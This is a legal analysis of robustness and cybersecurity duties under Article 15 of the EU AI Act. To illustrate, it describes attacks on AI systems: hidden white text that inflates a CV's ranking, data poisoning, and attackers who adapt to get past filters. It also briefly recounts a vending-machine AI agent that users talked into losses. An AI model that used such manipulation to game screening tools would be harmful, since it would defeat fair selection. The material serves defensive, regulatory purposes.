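# Robustness Requirements for High-Risk AI: Properties of the Model or Duties of Process?

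## What does EU law require of high-risk AI systems?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its requirements for a system depend mostly on the system's purpose. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses under strict requirements, puts lighter duties on limited-risk uses, and leaves most other systems alone. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, in a separate chapter.

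Article 15, one of the strict requirements, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists several attacks to address, including inputs designed to fool the model, but gives no numerical thresholds. A company therefore has to work out whether it must provide a model that passes some test, a product that behaves safely as a whole, or only proof that its staff assessed the risks, ran tests and kept records. The answer determines what the company measures and what an inspector can treat as a violation.

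### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 6 of the Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One is through product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and if that product needs an assessment by an outside body before it goes on the market.

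An AI system that watches for obstacles and decides when a lift's doors close can injure someone if it closes them at the wrong moment. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page therefore treats it as a safety component, even if its maker only wanted to move people efficiently. Lifts also need an outside assessment under EU law, so the system meets both conditions. An AI system that recommends music in a connected toy fails the first condition, because picking the wrong song doesn't injure anyone.

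The second condition can also exclude a system. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the European Commission's official guidance for medical devices, includes a table of device classes, which the law firm Hogan Lovells reprints. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III meet the high-risk conditions, but the simplest class I devices do not, because no outside body examines them.

An AI system can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use as sensitive. Point 4 of the annex (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, including systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the typical case of a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and hands the recruiter a score or a "top 5" for each vacancy. The tool is high-risk even though the recruiter may overrule its ranking, because the ranking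 is a primary input to the decision.

Annex III, unlike Annex I, has an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission considers a tool that only schedules interviews to be exempt. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. The exact boundaries may still change. Article 6 required the Commission to publish classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but consultation on a draft began on 19 May, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

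Most of the duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The company that sells the CV-ranking tool is the provider, even if a contractor wrote all the code. The employer who uses the tool is a "deployer" and has fewer duties. Providers often buy the central component, such as a language model that another company trained, and are still responsible for how it behaves. The Act requires most suppliers of such components to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

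### How EU product law works

The AI Act follows a template that the EU has used for decades to regulate toys, lifts and machines. The statute sets only "essential requirements", which state in general terms how the product must be safe. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies then fill in the detail by writing harmonised standards, which can specify tests, methods and documents. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it enjoys a "presumption of conformity". Under the AI Act, this means that authorities presume the system complies with whatever requirements the standard covers, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. The standards are voluntary, but a provider who doesn't follow them must make the full case for compliance itself.

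Before a product goes on the market, a conformity assessment must establish that it meets the requirements. Depending on the product, the provider carries out the assessment alone or brings in a "notified body", an outside organisation that the state has designated for the job. Market surveillance authorities monitor products on sale. They can demand the technical documentation, order the provider to fix a defect, and take the product off the market if the provider does not fix it.

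The template lets legislators leave a phrase like "appropriate level" undefined, because they expect a standard to specify later what it means for a particular kind of product. That works well enough once the standard is published, but the standard for Article 15 has not been published. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard for the AI Act's high-risk rules, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

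### What Article 15 covers

Ordinary product law does little to address the ways AI systems in particular fail. The recitals of the 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, list poor robustness and vulnerability to attack among the risks that the high-risk requirements are meant to address. Article 15 covers these two risks in five paragraphs, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page contains the full text.

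Paragraph 1 sets the general rule that providers must design and develop high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology institutes to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The legislators evidently knew that there were no agreed ways to measure these properties. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

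Paragraph 4 covers robustness in the legal sense, which means resilience to unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies. These can arise inside the system or in its surroundings, especially where it interacts with people or other systems. The provider may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also remove or reduce the risk that its biased outputs feed back into what it learns from. For example, a CV-ranking tool that learns from recent hires will be learning partly from its own earlier rankings.

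Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity and requires systems to be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. They must also include, "where appropriate", measures against a list of attacks specific to AI, two of which matter most for what follows.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. Suppose a job applicant pastes the whole job advertisement into her CV in white letters on a white background. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the ranking tool also processes the hidden text, scores her as a perfect match and moves her to the top. In an image, the altered pixels can be too faint for a person to notice.

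*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when someone manipulates the data a model learns from. If the maker of the ranking tool retrains it every month on records from a public job portal, an attacker could fill the portal with fake records of graduates from one university who all failed their probation. The next version of the tool would rank real graduates of that university lower, and their CVs would not show why.

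*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and it can occur without an attacker. Suppose the lift maker trained its obstacle detector on pictures from office lobbies and then sells the lift to a hospital. The detector may miss beds, drip stands and people in wheelchairs because they rarely appeared in the training pictures. Article 15 does not use the term, but the problem fits best under paragraph 4, which covers faults arising from the environment, and paragraph 1, which requires consistent performance.

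Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for all of these problems, and "adversarial robustness" when there is an attacker. The Act treats resistance to an attacker as part of cybersecurity, so a research paper on a model's robustness may be relevant to paragraph 5 but not to paragraph 4.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Rules in this field can require a result or a process, and they can apply to the model or the system. A performance requirement sets how the product must behave, however its maker achieves that. A process requirement obliges the organisation to carry out certain activities, such as assessing risks, running tests and keeping records. The *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The *system* is the model together with its interfaces, filters, sensors, data flows and human checks.

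These two distinctions are independent. A rule about performance or process can apply to either the model or the wider system, so there are four possible kinds of rule. In the examples below, the two process rules are from the AI Act as amended in 2026, and the two performance rules are invented.

| | About the model | About the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| **Result** | The obstacle detector must recognise 99% of the people in a fixed set of test images, including images that a tester has altered to fool it. | The lift doors must not close on a person, even when the camera fails. |
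| **Process** | Article 10(1): where developers train a model with data, they must use data sets that meet set quality criteria. | Article 72(3): the provider must have a plan for monitoring the system after sale. |

If the lift camera's model overlooks a wheelchair but a simple light barrier stops the doors, the model has failed but the system has worked. The system can also fail with an excellent model, if the model's warning reaches the door motor a second late. Process duties and robustness are separate too. A provider can carry out every test in its plan, file every report and still sell a ranking tool that can be fooled by white text. Another provider might sell a robust tool but have no records to prove it.

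Evidence that settles whether one kind of requirement is met may be of little use for another. A high score on adversarial tests is good evidence of a model's robustness but weak evidence of that of a lift that uses it. An auditor who finds the monitoring plan in order has confirmed only that the provider has a plan.

### When the rules apply

Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, and a year later for products under Annex I. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, according to the Council statement on *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The resulting Regulation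 (EU) 2026/1744 is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products under Annex I. That is a delay of sixteen months for the CV-ranking tool and twelve for the lift. According to recital 40 of the amendment, the standards, common specifications, guidance and national enforcement authorities were all late, and starting on time would have raised compliance costs by more than the legislators thought justified. Without the delay, companies would have had to reach an "appropriate level" before anyone had told them what that level was.

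If a provider sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to that system only if its design later changes significantly. A ranking tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and is never significantly redesigned could remain outside Article 15 indefinitely, which gives providers some reason to launch early. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

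The amendment did not change the wording of Article 15. The copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* has the same five paragraphs under the new dates. But changes elsewhere in the Act affect how the article applies. A new Article 42(3) covers systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Systems that meet the conditions in that law also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The legislators repeated this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act to make it easier to find.

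A new Article 2(13) may matter more. It requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 can be limited for products under Annex I because the law for those products already protects people at least as well. For the lift maker, lift law could then replace part of Article 15.

The European Union moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of Annex I where the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, do not apply directly. It required the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028. A camera that stops an industrial robot when a worker steps too close will therefore be subject to rules that the Commission has not yet written.

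## Does Article 15 demand a result or only measures?

French law distinguishes a duty of result from a duty of effort. A carrier who accepts a parcel owes a result, and is in breach if the parcel never arrives, however careful the driver was. A doctor usually owes only effort, and must treat the patient competently but does not promise a cure. If Article 15 creates a duty of result, a market surveillance authority can test a ranking tool and act on the outcome. If it creates a duty of effort, the authority has to find something the provider did wrong or failed to do.

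The article's wording gives some support to both readings. The table sorts the main phrases, quoted from the text on the European Commission's website.

| Phrase | Paragraph | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "achieve an appropriate level" | 1 | Result | A system can miss the level however hard its maker worked. |
| "perform consistently" | 1 | Result | The phrase concerns the system's behaviour over time. |
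| "as resilient as possible" | 4 | Result, within limits | The system must have the property, up to what is possible. |
| "technical and organisational measures" | 4 | Process | The provider must do something. |
| "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" | 5 | Result | The system must have the property, and the sentence sets no limit. |
| "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | 5 | Process | The phrase governs the choice of defences. |
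| "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to" attacks | 5 | Process | The provider must put defences in place, if the case calls for them. |

Paragraphs 4 and 5 both first state how the system must be, then what the provider must do. Under paragraph 4, the system must be as resilient as possible, and a separate sentence adds that the provider must take measures "in this regard", so the measures are required in addition to the result. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a close legal reading of the article, combines these two sentences into a single duty on the provider to take measures to ensure that the system is as resilient as possible. On that version, a provider who took sensible measures has a fair claim to have complied.

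Paragraph 1 is harder to sort, but it makes success part of the duty. Its main verbs, "designed and developed", describe activities, so a provider could argue that it owes only a design process aimed at the right level. However, the system must be designed "in such a way that" it achieves that level. An engineer required to design a bridge so that it carries 40 tonnes has not done so if it carries only 30.

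### What "consistently" could mean

The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, but it does not define consistent performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance could count as consistency. Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Suppose two ranking tools each handle 90% of manipulated CVs correctly, averaged over three months. One scores 90 every month, so its variance is zero. The other scores 99, 81 and 90, so its variance is 54. An employer who relied on the second tool in the second month would have had 19% of manipulated CVs handled incorrectly, compared with the three-month average of 10%.

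A tool that scored 40 every month would also have a variance of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside a required score. Some variation is unavoidable because the score depends on random starting values in training and on which inputs are in the test. How much variation a provider may tolerate depends on the use, and the Act contains no figure.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor proxies for whether an agent that pursues long tasks with little human supervision does its job. It describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted the stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. No single wrong output explained the losses. An agent running a vending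 machine would not be classed as high-risk, but a recruitment agent that found candidates, ranked them and invited some to interviews probably would be, and its provider would have the same trouble deciding what to measure.

### Why attacks count as cybersecurity

Before the EU classed attacks such as adversarial examples under cybersecurity, it treated them as part of robustness. The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group that the Commission had appointed, covered both accidents and attacks under the principle of "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI still placed resilience to attacks under "robustness and accuracy". According to Nolte and colleagues, who traced this history, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to put attacks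 under cybersecurity.

The older scheme survives in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Recital 27 treats resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance as part of "technical robustness". Recitals are not strictly binding, though the EU's Court of Justice gives them a lot of weight. The article is clear enough on this point that a court should follow it rather than the recital.

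The drafting history is less clear on whether Article 15 imposes a duty of result. The 2019 guidelines described an outcome, systems that "reliably behave as intended". The impact assessment for the 2021 proposal justified the requirements by saying that "substandard operators need to improve their procedures". The drafters apparently wanted both better systems and better procedures, and expected one to lead to the other.

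The split between faults and attacks also conflicts with the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect networks, information systems and the people who depend on them from cyber threats. A cyber threat can be any event that might do damage, including an accident. A power surge that knocks out the lift's camera is therefore a cybersecurity matter under the 2019 law and a robustness matter under the AI Act. Nolte and colleagues call this division artificial. The division causes practical trouble because Article 42(2) of the AI Act allows a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act to count towards the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it, which suggests that the wider definition applies after all.

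The two laws also differ in that the 2019 law defines cybersecurity as a set of activities, while paragraph 5 requires the system to be resilient. A court that applied the 2019 definition to paragraph 5 would bring that paragraph somewhat closer to a duty of process.

### Which tricks the list covers

In paragraph 5, the resilience requirement covers "system vulnerabilities" and the list of attacks covers "AI specific vulnerabilities", but the paragraph defines neither term. To tell them apart, Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows rules written by people.

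Under this test, the job applicant who hides the job advertisement in white text is not exploiting a weakness specific to AI, because the same trick would work on a simple program that counts keywords. Faint changes to the pixels of an image do exploit such a weakness, since they rely on what a model learned in training. Yet the Act's list includes any input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and the white text fits that description. The provider has a duty either way, because the general requirement of resilience covers all system vulnerabilities.

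The applicant is probably an "unauthorised third party", although a provider might object that the employer invited her to upload a CV. The employer authorised her to apply for the job, not to alter her own score. If a court disagreed, her trick would have to fall under paragraph 4, on errors arising from the system's interaction with people, and that paragraph would then cover deliberate attacks after all.

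### What level the provider owes

Article 15 contains no scale for determining the "appropriate level", so the provider has to work it out from Articles 8 and 9. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces both in their current form. Under Article 8(1), compliance takes account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". "Generally acknowledged" refers to what competent people in the field accept rather than the best result any laboratory has published.

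Article 9 requires a risk management system, under which the provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the process throughout the system's lifecycle. Article 9(5) permits residual risk if it "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify who judges, but in practice the provider judges first and an authority may disagree later.

Under these rules, the maker of the ranking tool might conclude that it has to check for white text. The tool helps decide who gets an interview, so an error can keep a qualified applicant from getting a job. The trick is well known, and so is a remedy, which is to compare the text in the file with the text a person would see on the page. A tool without any such check is below the state of the art. Article 9(5) also requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so a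 warning to recruiters would not be enough.

Article 9(4) calls for an "appropriate balance" between the Act's requirements. If a check for manipulated CVs rejected every CV with unusual formatting, it might exclude applicants who use assistive software, and the provider would have to loosen it. Some manipulated CVs would then get through, and the provider would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

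Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. For example, the provider might set a threshold that hidden text may lift a CV into the top 5 in no more than one case in a thousand. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for and that the employer can expect. Article 15(3) mentions only accuracy, so someone who reads only Article 15 would miss the duty to state robustness and cybersecurity levels.

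So there is a number, but the provider chooses it and has wide discretion in doing so. Nolte and colleagues point out that the same model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another.

The appropriate level also changes over time. Risk management under Article 9 includes data gathered after the sale, and the state of the art advances. A defence that was adequate at launch may be well below it three years later, so the provider has to keep checking.

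Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares the scheme to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from safety regulation. Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so compliance doesn't mean zero risk. The comparison is a little generous to providers because Article 9(5) refers to what is technically feasible and does not mention cost, although Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or information.

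ALARP also has a ceiling on acceptable risk. Teichmann concludes that nobody should deploy a high-risk system if its risk remains unacceptable even with state-of-the-art measures. Accepting this limit is an important concession for anyone who reads the Act as a duty of effort, because more effort does not exempt a provider from it.

### Is the robustness duty stricter than the cybersecurity duty?

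Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds stricter. Nolte and colleagues treat paragraph 1 as the general rule and paragraph 4 as its specification. On this reading, "appropriate" robustness means being "as resilient as possible".

This is tidy, but it leaves open where "as resilient as possible" stops. The lift maker could keep adding light barriers to the doors. Some limit has to come from Articles 8 and 9, both of which Nolte and colleagues apply. They accept that the provider may weigh robustness against other requirements and may leave an acceptable residual risk. With those limits, "as resilient as possible" is quite close in meaning to "appropriate".

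They nevertheless conclude from the wording that the robustness requirement is stricter, because a system must be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attacks. They suggest that a slightly lower duty of care is justified for attacks because attackers are harder to control, whereas faults are mostly within the provider's control.

The argument from wording is weak because "as possible" can lower a demand as easily as raise it. A teacher who tells a child with a cough to be as quiet as possible is asking for less than a teacher who tells the child to be quiet. The drafting history also suggests that the phrase lowers the demand. In both paragraphs, the Commission's 2021 proposal required systems to be "resilient", and negotiators later added "as possible" to the paragraph on faults. People who add those words to a flat requirement usually want to soften it,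 though the negotiators may have had another purpose.

The argument from control is better, but it doesn't match the line between the two paragraphs, because many faults have outside causes and many attacks succeed through weaknesses the provider could easily have fixed. The lift maker can't control the hospital that parks beds in front of the lift doors, or the sunlight that blinds the camera. But the maker of the ranking tool fully controls how its software reads a file, which is enough to stop white text.

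Article 9 also removes most of the difference. It requires providers to reduce every risk they have identified as far as technically feasible, whether the cause is a fault or an attacker, so they owe something like a maximum effort against both. At most, Article 15(4) might require an inexpensive improvement in robustness even where the risk is already acceptable. A provider who relied on Nolte and colleagues to test less thoroughly for attacks than for faults would be taking a considerable risk.

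### The case for a duty of result

The structure of the Act is the best evidence for a duty of result. Article 15 belongs to a section headed "Requirements for high-risk AI systems", and the duties of providers come in the next section, where Article 16 lists them. The provider must ensure that its systems comply with the requirements (point (a)). It must also have a quality management system that meets Article 17, with documented policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing and risk management (point (c)). If good procedures were enough to satisfy Article 15, point (a) would add very little to point (c).

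Other provisions fit this reading. Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that systems comply with the requirements, which would be circular if compliance meant only having tested. Article 16(k) requires providers to demonstrate that a system conforms when an authority makes a reasoned request. Evidence that staff followed the manual would not demonstrate that the system itself conforms.

Article 15(2) offers more limited support. It concerns how to measure the "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness, and a benchmark measures a system's performance rather than the effort behind it. But the paragraph does not mention cybersecurity by name, so it is weaker evidence about adversarial examples.

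### The case for a duty of effort

Nobody can build a complex model that resists every attack. Nolte and colleagues explain that a provider cannot anticipate every type of attack and that attackers adapt to defences. If a single successful attack violated Article 15, almost no system with a complex model could lawfully stay on the market. The legislators plainly meant to allow high-risk systems, so they cannot have meant Article 15 to require resistance to every attack.

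The list in paragraph 5 supports this because it includes measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks. A provider needs such measures only if prevention sometimes fails, so a law that requires them must allow for attacks that get past the first defences.

The process also helps to determine the level that Article 15 requires. Article 8(1) makes the risk management system relevant to compliance, and in that system the provider identifies the risks, chooses the measures, sets the thresholds and makes the first judgement of what is acceptable. If the provider does all of this competently, it is hard to see what independent standard an authority could use to judge the outcome, at least until there are harmonised standards. Without an agreed test to run, an inspector will review the provider's documentation.

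These are good arguments against a guarantee of perfect resistance, but a duty of result can require less than that. A fire door rated for thirty minutes will eventually burn through, but its maker must still ensure that it lasts thirty minutes. Article 15 most plausibly works the same way. The provider must achieve a certain level of resilience, and a provider whose system falls below that level violates the article even if the documentation is in order.

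The comparison has one serious weakness, which is that someone other than the door's maker decided on thirty minutes, while under the AI Act the provider, for now, proposes the level. Much of any dispute will therefore be about whether the provider chose sensibly, which looks a lot like a dispute about effort.

### A provider who did everything asked

Suppose the maker of the ranking tool assesses the risks, tests the tool against the known tricks, meets its threshold of one case in a thousand, keeps full records and monitors the tool after the sale. Eight months later, some applicants are getting to the top of the list by cheating.

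If the attacks used a trick that nobody in the field knew about, the two readings give nearly the same outcome. The provider has met a duty of effort, because it could not have tested for the trick. Under a duty of result, the successful attacks do not show that the tool was below the generally acknowledged state of the art when it went on sale. But the trick is now a known risk, so the provider has to reassess it under Article 9 and, if the tool no longer complies, correct the tool.

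If the trick was plain white text and the provider's test plan left it out, neither reading excuses the provider. A duty of effort requires competent effort, and a plan that omits a well-known trick is not competent. Only a much weaker reading, on which the provider just has to carry out its own plan, would excuse it. Articles 9 and 17 do not support that reading, because the procedures they require must lead to compliance.

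The two readings give different answers when an attack is well known but no available defence stops it reliably. Suppose the provider of a CV-ranking tool uses the best available defences, and one manipulated CV in five still gets through. The provider has met a duty of effort, but it has met a duty of result only if that failure rate is consistent with an appropriate level of cybersecurity for deciding who gets a job interview. If it is not, the provider must narrow the tool's use, add safeguards around it or keep it off the market. Article 9(5) leads to the same conclusion, because it requires the residual risk to be acceptable even when the provider has reduced it as far as it can.

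The two readings also differ on what the authority has to prove. An authority might test the tool itself and find that hidden text succeeds in one case in ten, although the instructions state one in a thousand. Under a duty of result, this is strong evidence of a violation, and the provider has to explain it. Under a duty of effort, it only gives the authority a reason to search the provider's files for a mistake. An authority with few specialists would find it much harder to prove a violation this way.

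### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission could settle some of this in the guidelines that Article 96 requires it to write on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Cypriot copy of a Commission announcement, lists them among the documents the Commission planned to develop in 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published them by the end of November.

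The Commission published guidance on other parts of the Act instead. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal only with whether the requirements apply. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported on the day they came out that further guidelines on compliance would follow. The guidelines on transparency appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November, as InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026) records. Four days later the Commission opened a consultation on a form that certain deployers will have to fill in to assess the impact of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact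 assessment*.

The lift maker is also waiting for guidelines on how the AI Act fits together with sectoral laws. The Commission must publish them by 1 August 2027, according to the timetable in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the law firm Abreu Advogados' summary of the 2026 amendment.

None of these guidelines will bind the courts. The Court of Justice has the final say on what "appropriate" means, and a dispute over Article 15 is unlikely to reach it until well after the article starts to apply.

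## Must the model itself be robust, or the whole system?

Article 15 applies to "high-risk AI systems", but most research on robustness measures models, which are easier to study. A researcher can download a model, run it on a public set of test images and compare its score with other models' scores. The lift maker's system consists of a particular camera, model, light barrier and door motor in a particular building, so hardly anyone outside the company can repeat a test of it.

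Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act separately regulates only general-purpose models. A model built for one task, such as the lift's obstacle detector, falls under Article 15 only as part of a system. A good score for the model is therefore not enough to show that the system complies, but the implications of a bad score are less clear.

### Testing each part or only the whole

Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider must assess each component separately, including the model, and then combine the results into a judgement on the system. They rely on the list of attacks in paragraph 5, which refers to training data, pre-trained components, the model and its inputs, and they think the provider must examine at least these parts. They also suggest a formal description of how to evaluate the whole system, because one safeguard can affect how another works.

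*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by Henrik Junklewitz and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats the cybersecurity requirement as applying to the system as a whole and not directly to its components. Under its guiding principles, the provider must assess security risks in light of the system's design and then reduce them. This work must continue over time and combine proven cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI. The report also acknowledges that methods for securing models have limits. A system with a vulnerable model can still comply if measures elsewhere address the risk.

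The report analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal and covered only cybersecurity, but the final article still places the duty on systems. Paragraph 4 takes the same approach to faults, since it allows a provider to achieve robustness through a backup.

The two readings are closer than they look. Nolte and colleagues want the provider to assess every component but don't claim that every component must pass. A proper risk assessment, as the Joint Research Centre describes it, would usually include the model too. The readings differ over a provider who tested only the finished product. If the maker of the CV-ranking tool submitted thousands of manipulated CVs and counted how many reached the top 5, but never tested the language model by itself, Nolte and colleagues would say that it skipped a required step, however good the result. On the system reading, that testing may be enough.

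Reading the requirement as applying to the whole system fits the text better. Paragraph 5 lists attacks, and a provider can counter an attack on the model with a measure elsewhere in the system, such as a filter that rejects altered CVs before they reach the model. The list also applies only "where appropriate", which is a weak basis for a duty to assess every part in every case. The proposal to assess components is still sound engineering advice, because a provider who knows only the overall failure rate can't tell which safeguard that rate depends on.

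Other layers can make up for a weak model only if they don't share its weakness. A coat with a strange pattern might hide a person from the lift's camera model, but the person would still interrupt a light barrier's beam. A second camera running the same model would probably miss the person too.

Sometimes no safeguard outside the model is available. The European Commission's researchers warn that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies may be unable to meet the cybersecurity requirement. The warning seems most relevant to systems whose output nobody can check, such as a medical tool that predicts a disease from patterns no doctor can see, because the provider has few other safeguards to add if the model is easy to fool.

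### An invented example with three layers

The figures in this example are invented. A CV-screening system uses a language model to rank applicants, and 60% of specially crafted CVs mislead the model. An input filter checks each CV first and misses 5% of the crafted ones. A recruiter reads the CVs at the top of the ranking and misses half of the crafted ones. An attack succeeds only if it gets past the filter, the model and the recruiter.

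| | Filter misses | Model is fooled by | Recruiter misses | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker ignores the filter | 5% | 60% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Attacker adapts to the filter | 80% | 60% | 50% | 24% |

The last column is the product of the other three. In the first row, 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.015, or 1.5%. Multiplying is correct only if the layers fail independently, so that a crafted CV that passes the filter is no more likely than any other to mislead the model or the recruiter.

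That may well be false, because the CVs that the filter misses could be the subtle ones, which also mislead the model and the recruiter. In the worst case, every CV that gets past the filter would succeed, and the rate would be 5% instead of 1.5%. Each layer would have the same score as before, so a provider who tested the layers separately would not notice the difference.

Adaptation changes the scores. Suppose an applicant learns that the filter looks for hidden text, and puts the same material into an ordinary-looking career summary. Suppose also that the filter misses 80% of such CVs. If the layers still fail independently, 24% of attacks now succeed, sixteen times as many as before. But the disguise might also weaken the attack. If the reworded CVs misled the model in only 30% of cases, 12% of attacks would succeed. To measure the actual rate, the provider has to test the assembled system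 with the filter switched on, using attacks designed with knowledge of the filter.

A rival system might have no filter and the same kind of recruiter, but a better model, which crafted CVs mislead in only 10% of cases even when the attacker knows the system well. Its overall rate would be 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. The system with the weak model is safer against attackers who ignore the filter, at 1.5%, but almost five times worse against attackers who adapt to it. An employer who compared only the models would choose the wrong system in the first case, and one who relied on a test with unprepared attackers would choose the wrong one in the second.

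It is also doubtful whether the provider may count the recruiter as part of the system, because the Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and the recruiter works for the employer. Without the recruiter's checks, the rates double to 3% and 48%. Ignoring human checks altogether would be odd, since Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. But a provider who relies on recruiters to catch half of the manipulated CVs needs evidence that they still do so when they are busy and the tool has given those CVs its highest scores.

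Anthropic's vending machine experiment included a safeguard of this kind. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that, in a later round, the company used improved models and better oversight tools, and added a second AI agent as "CEO". Results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This is only one case, and the two offices may have differed in many ways, but good results with one group of users did not carry over to another.

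### What the makers of general-purpose models owe

The screening company probably did not train its own language model. If it bought one from a large AI developer, that developer may have duties under Article 55 (Future of Life Institute, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The article covers only the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the duties apply whether the developer provides the model by itself or inside a system or product.

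Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unlike Article 15, these rules already apply. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

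Nolte and colleagues ask whether the "adequate" cybersecurity required by Article 55 means less than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. In English, "adequate" can suggest a bare minimum. But the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word for both, so the difference is probably an accident of drafting. They also note a larger gap in Article 55, which has no counterpart to the robustness duty in Article 15(4) and so does not require a general-purpose model to cope with noisy data or distribution shift. If the language model handles CVs from career changers badly, the screening company has to deal with it.

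As worded, the adversarial testing duty requires the developer only to test "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". A test that exposes a serious weakness fulfils this duty as well as one that finds nothing. The duties to mitigate risks and to ensure adequate cybersecurity require more than testing, but Article 55 does not specify a threshold for meeting them.

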